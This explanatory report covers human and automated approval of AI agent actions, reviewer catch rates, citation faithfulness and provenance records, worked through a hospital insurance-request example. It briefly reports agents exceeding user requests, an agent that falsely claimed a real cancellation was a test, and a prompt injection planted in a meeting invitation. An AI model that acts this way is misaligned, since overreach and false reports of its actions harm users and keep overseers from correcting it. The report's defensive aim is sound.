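In ordinary use, people rejected 3% of the single actions that Claude Code asked them to approve and 39% of the plans. The difference suggests that people think harder about plans, but these rates don't measure how well people notice danger. Most single actions are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

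Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how people respond to dangerous commands. Each tester worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through the session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was about.

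Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked. Adding these testers to the automated reviewer would therefore have raised the total only slightly, to 943 commands, or 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

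The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers had nothing at stake, and someone about to delete their employer's database might check more carefully. The company doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated reviewer blocked in this test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

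Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

#### An independent test with ordinary users

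People did much better in an independent study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 7, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

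People who approved or blocked each action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. A second group used an automated reviewer that allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the person. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. The 10 referred actions included all seven overreaching ones, so a person approved every overreaching action that went through in this group.

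A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who had to approve or block each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the assistant was about to act, and they usually said yes. People in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

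The 59.6% and the 13.6% are not directly comparable. Yan's sessions were short and the overreach was often mild. Some participants may have been happy to pay $12 for travel insurance they hadn't asked for, whereas nobody wants a destructive command. But the study shows that referring the right actions to a person is not enough if the person then approves them.

### What an inattentive reviewer is worth

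The basic ask-or-act rule, under which asking pays when q × L > c, assumes that the person always catches the error. Let r now stand for the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, instead of the chance that the person is wrong. Review then prevents an average loss of r × q × L, so asking pays when

r × q × L > c.

With the earlier figures (q = 0.02, L = $2,000 and c = $5), the value of a review depends heavily on r.

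| Catch rate r | Average loss prevented per request | Left after the $5 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.00 | $35.00 |
| 0.136 | $5.44 | $0.44 |
| 0.05 | $2.00 | −$3.00 |

The two lower rates come from Anthropic's study and serve only as illustrations. They are for testers reviewing dangerous commands, and a clerk reading insurance requests could do much better or worse. With these costs, the break-even catch rate is 12.5%.

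Showing the reviewer fewer but riskier requests helps a lot. In the earlier example, the riskiest 100 of 1,000 requests contained 15 errors, so q rises to 0.15 for that group. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors then prevents an average loss of $40.80 per request. The catch rate would probably also improve, because Mr B would read a tenth as much.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose catch rate falls with the workload:

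r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of actions reviewed so far, and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The catch rate then falls to 70% by the fortieth action and never drops below 20%.

Turan combined this reviewer with an automated one that scored the risk of 125 difficult coding actions. With C = 25, sending every action to the person let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, because the person was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived. The result follows from an assumed fatigue curve that Turan did not fit to data from real people, so neither the 64% nor the 42% is a guide for a hospital. But the model shows how sending a person more actions to review could make a system less safe.

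### Inside the automated reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how the company built its reviewer, a language model separate from the agent. The reviewer checks commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Claude Code allows read-only tools without review, as well as edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can inspect later.

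The first stage outputs only a yes or no and is instructed to block an action if in doubt. Actions that pass can run at once. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. This saves time and money because most actions never need the slower second stage.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to a bad decision, for example through a claim that the user had already agreed. It also does not receive the tool outputs, because a file or web page can contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included the explanations and outputs, the reviewer did worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic left out the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

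Hiding this material limits what the reviewer can check. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. In the hospital, a reviewer built this way would see the clerk's instruction and the call to the sending tool, but not the physiotherapy record. It therefore could not notice a wrong treatment date, though it might stop a request marked as urgent without permission.

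When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user for input.

#### How often it was wrong

In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own employees' work and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. Because 52 is a small sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

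In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. A hospital's reviewer could likewise take "sort out Ms A's request" as permission to withdraw an earlier request.

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Anthropic's error rates would give these averages:

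| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions allowed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms and lets one more dangerous action through. Only about 8 of the remaining 48 blocks are correct, because harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones. A person could read all 48 blocked actions carefully, which nobody could do with 10,000 actions, but would never see the one or two dangerous actions that the reviewer allowed.

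The reviewer did far worse in a harder test by outside researchers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with deliberately vague limits and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that the reviewer never checked edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions and which agents often used to get the same effect as a command. Even among the actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the bad ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

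The researchers say their result does not contradict Anthropic's because it reflects different work. They tested the version available in April, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the system it protects. But a hospital should not assume that an 89% catch rate for clearly dangerous commands would carry over to vague requests.

### The dispute over replacing human approval

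Some security executives think approving each action is already impractical. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, reports that Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, said keeping a human in the loop is too slow for many defences against attacks by agents. That argument depends on speed, so it is much weaker for Ms A's scan, where a few minutes' delay does no harm.

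Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes a broader case against requiring people to approve every action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene.

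The data fit that account, but they do not show that people interrupted at the right moments. Experienced users may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more correction. Software is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works, whereas Mr B can't test a request before the insurer reads it.

People who monitor an AI system also need a way to stop it quickly. In a poll described in ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

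#### Who answers for the action

A catch rate does not measure accountability. If the hospital sends an insurer a false statement, the insurer will want to know who authorised it, and an automated reviewer cannot be held responsible for the decision. ISACA describes a model in which an agent must obtain a person's cryptographic signature before any high-risk operation, such as a financial transfer. This gives auditors a reliable record of who approved what. Some laws also require human oversight, regardless of catch rates.

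A signature shows that someone approved an action, but not that they understood it. In Yan's third group, people had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. An organisation that collects such approvals can blame a clerk for errors that no tired person would have caught. It seems fairer to hold managers responsible for the design of the approval process, including how many requests they expect one person to read.

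#### High-stakes work

People disagree most about human review of work where a mistake would be severe. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that in aerospace and defence, a security strategy has already failed if it relies on a person to spot a tiny deviation in a 10,000-line log. It recommends that people audit the rules that govern agents instead of individual transactions. By contrast, IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at an August conference called for human oversight of high-risk actions.

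Anthropic's own advice is to keep human review for such cases. In March it wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In August, in the same article that reported the 13.6%, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. (Production systems are the ones that customers or staff actually depend on.)

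This advice conflicts with the study less than it appears to. The testers were approving a stream of routine prompts, whereas an engineer who reviews two production changes a week can consider each one carefully. The engineer may also know facts that are not available to an automated reviewer limited to messages and tool calls, such as that the hospital is moving its records to a new system that evening. But Anthropic did not test careful review of rare, important changes, so the catch rate for that kind of review is unknown.

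Auto mode has still spread quickly. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default by 12 November. The configuration for work covered by HIPAA still starts with manual approval.

The hospital could combine the methods for Ms A's request. The enforcement point would reject anything outside the scope, an automated reviewer would check the remaining calls against the clerk's instruction, and Mr B would approve the final submission. The first two checks would leave him fewer bad requests to catch, but they could make him trust the rest too much.

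### Testing the person at the gate

The hospital can measure how well Mr B reviews requests by planting known errors among them, a method Mitchell and colleagues suggest for testing human reviewers. It might add 50 faulty requests to his queue over several months, using software to keep them from reaching the insurer even if he approves them. If he catches 30, his catch rate is about 0.6, and at the costs given earlier, his review prevents an average loss of $24 per request. The hospital could then use his own catch rate instead of figures borrowed from programmers.

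If he catches only a few, the hospital could shorten his sessions, move him between tasks or group related requests so that he can compare them. Before he opens the assistant's draft, it could also have him note which records he expects to see, which makes him less likely to accept the draft unquestioningly. The person who approves requests should not have a target for how many go out, since that rewards approving them.

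Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. People may also learn to look for planted errors and miss real ones that look different. The hospital should therefore base the planted errors on mistakes its assistant has made, and tell Mr B that some of the requests will be tests.

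## Linking statements to the sources that support them

Before Mr B approves Ms A's request, he needs to know whether the statements in it are true. If the draft includes the sentence "Ms A completed six weeks of physiotherapy," a citation beside it should take him to the entry in the physiotherapy record that gives the dates. How much he can rely on the citation depends partly on how the assistant attached it.

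### Three ways to attach a citation

The simplest method is for the model to write citations as it answers. The harness numbers the passages it retrieves, and the model outputs a number after each statement. It generates this number like any other token, so nothing ensures that the number is right. The model can cite the X-ray report for a sentence about physiotherapy, invent a web address or leave out the citation.

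In another method, the model writes the whole answer first, and software then searches for a passage that matches each statement. This can produce a citation for nearly every statement, including those the model made up. For instance, the software might match the sentence about six weeks of physiotherapy to a letter recommending six weeks of physiotherapy. The wording is close, but a recommendation does not prove that the treatment took place. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation added afterwards cannot reflect how the model arrived at the statement.

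Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, suspected that a Westlaw legal research tool added its citations this way. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suggested that it suppressed citations to any case that Westlaw's database had flagged as no longer good law, which would have left the statements that most needed checking without citations.

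The third method builds the answer from quoted passages. The model chooses the passages, and software copies them word for word and records where each one starts and ends. This prevents misquotation, but a quotation can still mislead. For example, "no improvement" means something different if the full sentence was "no improvement until the third week". The model may also pick passages that support the request and skip one that doesn't. Any linking sentences it writes between the quotations can also be wrong.

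The hospital can have software copy the physiotherapy dates straight from the database into the form and attach the reference, so the model can't get either wrong. The model has to summarise the doctor's note in its own words, but a second program can check each citation in the summary before Mr B sees it. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), small models built for this kind of checking match large ones at a fraction of the cost.

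### Four questions about a citation

A citation that is sound in one respect can still be useless in another. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader's purpose. Wallat and colleagues also ask whether the model used the source at all.

| Question | How Ms A's draft could fail | What can check it |
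|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | It cites a physiotherapy report that nobody wrote | Software that looks up the document |
| Does it support the statement? | The record shows three weeks of treatment, not six | A person or model that reads both |
| Did the model use it? | The model wrote "six weeks" out of habit, and the record happens to agree | An experiment that changes the model's input |
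| Is it reliable and current? | A radiologist has since corrected the X-ray report | Dates and version records, and someone who knows the subject |

Invented sources get the most publicity, partly because courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that did not exist. They are also the easiest failure to catch. *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) reported that AI search tools were fabricating links, and a program that tries to open each link would find most of these.

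A real source can be out of date. One legal tool in Magesh and colleagues' study described a rule on car searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Assistants seem to do better at choosing reputable sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% of the sources cited by models with web search came from outlets rated as generally credible. However, an article from a credible outlet may still not contain the claim it is cited for.

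### Counting supported statements and sound citations

Researchers usually measure citation support with two rates. Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose Ms A's draft makes five statements and has six citations.

| Statement | Passage cited | Does it support the statement? |
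|---|---|---|
| The X-ray shows no cause for the pain | X-ray report | Yes |
| | Scan order | No |
| Physiotherapy began on 7 September | Physiotherapy record, start date | Yes |
| The pain persisted after treatment | Physiotherapy record, outcome | Yes |
| | Doctor's latest note | Yes |
| The examination found no positive orthopaedic sign | Doctor's first note | No |
| Treatment lasted six weeks | None | – |

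Three of the five statements are supported, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations are sound, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%. The useless citation to the scan order lowers only precision, because the X-ray report supports the statement by itself. The statement about the length of treatment lacks a citation, which lowers only recall.

Neither rate reflects how much a statement matters. The insurer's decision could depend on the length of treatment, which has no citation. If the assistant added four trivial statements, such as "the doctor has ordered a scan", each with a sound citation, recall would rise to 7/9 (78%) and precision to 8/10 (80%), but the request would be no better. Wallat and colleagues warn that citations that only repeat information from the question can skew scores in this way. The hospital would do better to list the statements the insurer relies on and require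 support for each.

An unsupported statement is not necessarily false. The treatment may well have lasted six weeks, but Mr B cannot tell from the draft.

### Tests in medicine, law and news

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their software, SourceCheckup, split the answers into separate statements, downloaded the cited pages and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources to see whether the source supported the statement. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

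The rate for whole answers is a harsh measure, because one unsupported statement fails an answer. If each statement had a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements would be fully supported only 35% of the time. Software also did the checking, and in an early version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), it agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. That agreement is high enough to show a serious problem but leaves some doubt about the exact rates.

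Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools in spring 2024 and judged the answers by hand. They had written or collected the questions and registered them publicly before the main tests. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third. The makers had advertised much better results, with LexisNexis promising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

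The cited cases were often real. In one answer, Westlaw's tool credited the US Supreme Court with the opposite of what it had decided. In another, it presented a company's promise to its customers as the court's own view. Errors like these are harder to catch than an invented case because a lawyer has to open the case, read it and work out who is speaking.

Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Lexis+ AI was the most useful of the three tools, with 65% of its answers correct and properly sourced. Some questions had false premises or asked about changes in the law, and a lawyer's ordinary questions might be easier. However, the tools also hallucinated on general legal research. LexisNexis released a new version of its product after the test, so these rates describe the 2024 tools.

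For news, the best-known test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in May and June 2025, then rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31%.

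The rates behind that average varied widely between products. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini often wrote phrases like "according to CBC News" but linked to other outlets or gave no link. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. But the other three assistants received the same request and seldom made this error.

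The journalists also found present-tense claims that cited old sources. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations, such as altered or invented words. Having software copy the quotations from the source would prevent these errors.

The rates for medical statements (30%), legal answers (17% to 33%) and news answers (31%) are similar, but they measure different things. A long answer has more chances to fail than a single statement, and the EBU and BBC's 31% includes answers with no source.

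### How far newer models have moved

The most direct evidence of improvement comes from the BBC, which had run a similar test six months before the international one. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

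*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest 2026 counterpart to these studies for measuring whether sources support claims. It tested 14 models, each of which searched the web and wrote cited reports on research questions. Software then opened every link, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The results for five of the models were as follows.

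| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

Models now rarely fabricate links in this kind of work, but they still often make unsupported claims. The newer Claude and GPT models in the table did worse on support than their predecessors, so the hospital cannot assume that an upgrade will improve its citations.

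The low scores may partly reflect the scoring method. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This lowered a model's score when the citation was meant only for the last sentence. Claims the judge was unsure about also counted as failures. Other tests have produced higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. It also describes a harder test in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

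More searching reduced the share of claims that the sources supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers think that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Longer searches may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. An assistant preparing Ms A's request should therefore probably retrieve a few relevant records rather than everything it can find.

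Results were more encouraging in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on the day's BBC stories. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. On a smaller set of questions without answer options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average. Over 70% of the errors came from retrieving the wrong article or none, and a chatbot that found the right article nearly always answered correctly.

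This doesn't contradict Onweller and colleagues, because finding one fact in one article is much easier than writing a long report and tracking which of many pages supports each claim. Suzgun and colleagues also scored the answers rather than the support for each citation, so their test did not repeat the EBU and BBC study. Prior authorization is closer to the easier task, since most of what the insurer wants is in three or four short records.

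### Testing whether the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the model had the document in its input, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the statement. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital because it learned this in training, then cites a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful, because the page did not help cause the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

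Reading the answer and the source cannot reveal this, because they would look the same either way. But an engineer can remove the passage and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement:

drop = log P(statement | all passages) − log P(statement | all passages except this one)

Suppose the model gives "six weeks" a probability of 0.60 when it has all the records. If the probability falls to 0.03 without the physiotherapy record, the log probability drops by log(0.60/0.03), or about 3.0, which shows that the model was clearly relying on that record. If the probability falls only to 0.57, the log probability drops by about 0.05, and the model would probably have written "six weeks" without the record.

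Removing one passage at a time takes a separate run for every passage and can miss sources that contain the same information. If a discharge letter repeats treatment dates given in another document, removing either document alone may not change the model's output, even though the output depends on having one of them.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that removes random groups of passages and records the probability the model assigns to the statement after each removal. It then fits a simple equation that gives each passage a weight for its effect on that probability. Since a statement usually depends on only a few passages, the method pushes most weights to zero, which lets it work with fewer runs. In one example, it needed 32 runs to score 98 sentences. The method requires the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to models do not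 always provide.

ContextCite can also trace a mistake to its source. If the record mentions six sessions and the model writes "six weeks", a check for support will show only that the record doesn't support the statement. ContextCite can identify the line about six sessions, which shows the engineer what the model misread.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by adding text instead of removing it. They asked Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, to answer questions with citations. They then took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted them into other documents where they had no meaningful context. When the model made the same statement again, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had identified it as relevant but had not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something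 else.

So a matching phrase was often enough to make the model cite a document. The 57% figure is the rate for documents altered to induce a citation, not the share of all the model's citations that are unfaithful. The experiment covers one model from 2024 and assumes that adding the text did not change how the model reached its answer.

If the record shows six weeks of treatment, Mr B's request is true however the model arrived at it, and the insurer needs nothing more. But faithfulness matters to whoever decides whether the assistant is fit for use, because a model that writes "six weeks" regardless of the record will be right about Ms A and wrong about the next patient, who had three. The hospital could therefore have Mr B check support in each request, and have its engineers test faithfulness on a sample before they install a new model. The engineers could change the treatment dates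 in some test records and see whether the drafts change too.

### What readers do with citations

Most readers do not seem to open the links to sources. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Even those who do may not check every answer, and clicking a link does not mean they compared the page with the claim.

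Professionals have more reason to check sources. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some doctors said that looking at the references gives them a sense of security. One liked Perplexity because it shows its sources. But looking over a list of sources tells a doctor only whether the sources are reputable. Onweller and colleagues' results suggest that the links would usually work and lead to relevant pages, so a doctor could feel reassured without learning whether those pages support the advice.

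Citations might make wrong answers more convincing. A survey that Reeves describes in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) found that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. If so, a familiar name could lend credibility to a claim that the outlet never made, and the EBU and BBC study found many such claims. A review of patient information, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that invented references can make what patients read seem more legitimate than it is.

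This is plausible, but surveys and warnings do not measure the effect. Measuring it would take an experiment in which people see the same wrong answer with and without citations. The hospital could run a small version by adding a few false citations to the planted errors it uses to test Mr B. If he misses most of them, he is trusting the citations too much.

### Linking to a passage or to a whole document

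People are more likely to check a citation if checking is quick. Suppose Mr B needs two minutes to find the relevant line when a citation links to a whole file, but ten seconds when the link opens at a highlighted sentence. Checking the six citations in Ms A's draft would then take one minute with links to sentences but 12 minutes with links to files, and a busy clerk will probably skip a 12-minute check.

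Some links are too broad to be useful. In the EBU and BBC study, Ukraine's public broadcaster found assistants citing front pages and topic pages, which made it almost impossible to verify the information. Assistants also listed unnecessary sources. Perplexity listed nine for an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. The others included an article about first-class train seats.

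Links to passages have a different weakness, because the highlighted sentence may mean something else in context. When Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, its output stated that sleeping on state-owned land without permission was a crime in Missouri. It cited a case that described the law, but the state's supreme court had struck the law down in that same case. A link to the description alone would have appeared to confirm the answer.

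The hospital could show Mr B the highlighted sentence with the paragraph around it, the document's date and author, and a link to the rest if he has permission to open it. The database field is enough for the physiotherapy dates, but he should read the whole note for a doctor's opinion, since the next line may qualify it. If no passage supports a statement, the assistant should leave the citation visibly blank instead of filling it with the nearest match.

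## Recording where actions and data came from

Provenance is a record of where a statement, piece of data or action came from. Months later, the hospital may need it to find out why the assistant sent Ms A's request and on whose authority, for example if the insurer disputes the treatment dates or Ms A complains that a company has her records. A citation isn't enough for this, because it only lets Mr B check a sentence in the request.

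Most organisations apparently lack such records for their agents. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. They worry more about a call with a valid credential but no traceable person behind it than about a call with no credential, because the first looks legitimate.

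### What one record holds

Suppose the assistant submitted Ms A's request on 5 November. The record of that step could look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Send the insurer a request to approve Ms A's knee MRI", from the clinic's clerk at 9:10 |
| Delegation | Clerk to assistant to sending agent; one standard submission for this patient, until 5 p.m. |
| Records read | Scan order; X-ray report, version 2; doctor's note; three fields of the physiotherapy record |
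| Tool call | Submit draft 4 with three attachments; urgent: no |
| Source of each value | Recipient: registration system. Type of scan: scan order. Treatment dates: physiotherapy record. Urgent: hospital's template. Summary of examination: written by the model from the doctor's note |
| Rule | Enforcement point allowed the call under the prior authorization rule, version 3 |
| Approval | Mr B approved draft 4 at 11:40 |
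| Effect | Insurer's system accepted the request at 11:41 and returned a reference number |

An ordinary server log might contain only the time, the account and the call. The software has to capture the rest as the work happens, because much of it is hard to reconstruct later. For example, the hospital may have changed its rule by the time anyone asks, so the record needs the rule's version number. Tracking the source of each value takes the most work, since the harness has to follow every value from the moment it arrives.

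The enforcement point should also record the calls it refuses. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and then to send an email, and the enforcement point refuses both calls. It records the rule it applied and the untrusted source, so the user can see what happened and overrule the refusal if it was a mistake. Without that record, the user might never learn that somebody had planted the request.

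### Answering "why was this sent?"

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for such records, *PROV-DM*, in 2013. It defines an entity as a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a draft. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers a clerk or a hospital as well as an AI assistant. Named links between the three record, for example, that an activity used an entity or that one agent acted on behalf of another.

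W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. The chart's provenance record traces it back to figures grouped by region, and traces those figures to a government dataset and a list of regions. The record also shows that Derek, acting on behalf of a chart company, grouped the figures and drew the chart, so the blogger knows where the error could have entered and whom to ask.

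The hospital can trace Ms A's request to the evidence and authority behind it in the same way. The submission used draft 4, which came from a drafting step that used the X-ray report, the doctor's note and the physiotherapy fields. The sending agent acted for the assistant, the assistant for the clerk, and the clerk for the hospital. Under W3C's definition, whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome, so the hospital cannot hold the software solely responsible.

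These links can show that the drafting step read two letters and produced a draft, but they don't prove that both letters influenced the draft. W3C compares this to a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. PROV therefore has a separate link for derivation, and leaves it to others to establish when one thing derives from another.

### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

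*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do. The simplest designs log events in time order, which helps people reconstruct what happened. Others build a graph of how each step depended on earlier ones, or link individual claims to the evidence for and against them. Some systems use this information to block calls while the agent is running, and others analyse it afterwards. Few systems combine these abilities, and none of the benchmarks in the survey tests the whole path from evidence to final action.

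The survey also distinguishes links by how they came to exist. A harness can log that a step read a file. An engineer has to infer whether the file changed the outcome, and can test this by running the step again without it. The weakest links come only from the model's own output, such as a citation it writes. Wang and colleagues conclude that logging every token would not reveal what caused a decision. They would log steps instead and spend the money on ways to replay runs and on people who judge whether the evidence supports the claims.

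A model's explanation of its own action is also a declared link. If Mr B asks the assistant why it marked a scan as urgent, the model predicts a plausible answer, such as "The doctor's note describes severe pain." That might be the real reason, or the note might have played no part. The log can rule out some explanations, because the note cannot have been the reason if the harness had not fetched it before the call. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation reported that the cancellation had been a test, but a log of its calls would have shown that it was real.

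A model's statement of doubt, even when correct, may not affect what the model does. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), researchers sometimes got models to state that a claim of authority was fabricated or unverifiable, but their experiments did not establish that these statements determined whether the models made the tool call. Explanations are still worth keeping as clues for engineers, but not as proof.

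### Holding a call because of where a value came from

Provenance can prevent a bad action if software checks it before the call runs. Suppose a letter in Ms A's file gives a "new address" for insurance requests, and the model puts that address in the recipient field. Whether or not the letter is genuine, the software can detect that the recipient came from an untrusted document rather than from the clerk or the registration system, and hold the call until a person decides.

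Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, argue that such checks should apply separately to each field of a call. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss, the page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A single rule for the whole call would either block this harmless task or let a hostile page change the recipient.

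Their system, PACT, gives each field a role, such as target, command or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for it. Trusted constants rank highest, followed by the user's words, tool outputs and external content. When the agent combines two values x and y, the result gets the lower of their ranks:

trust(x combined with y) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

Copying an address into the assistant's notes and reading it back therefore does not make it more trusted. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a related system that counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row a value has passed through. The system treats two or more as a sign of a disguised injection, and treats any value from an unknown source as hostile.

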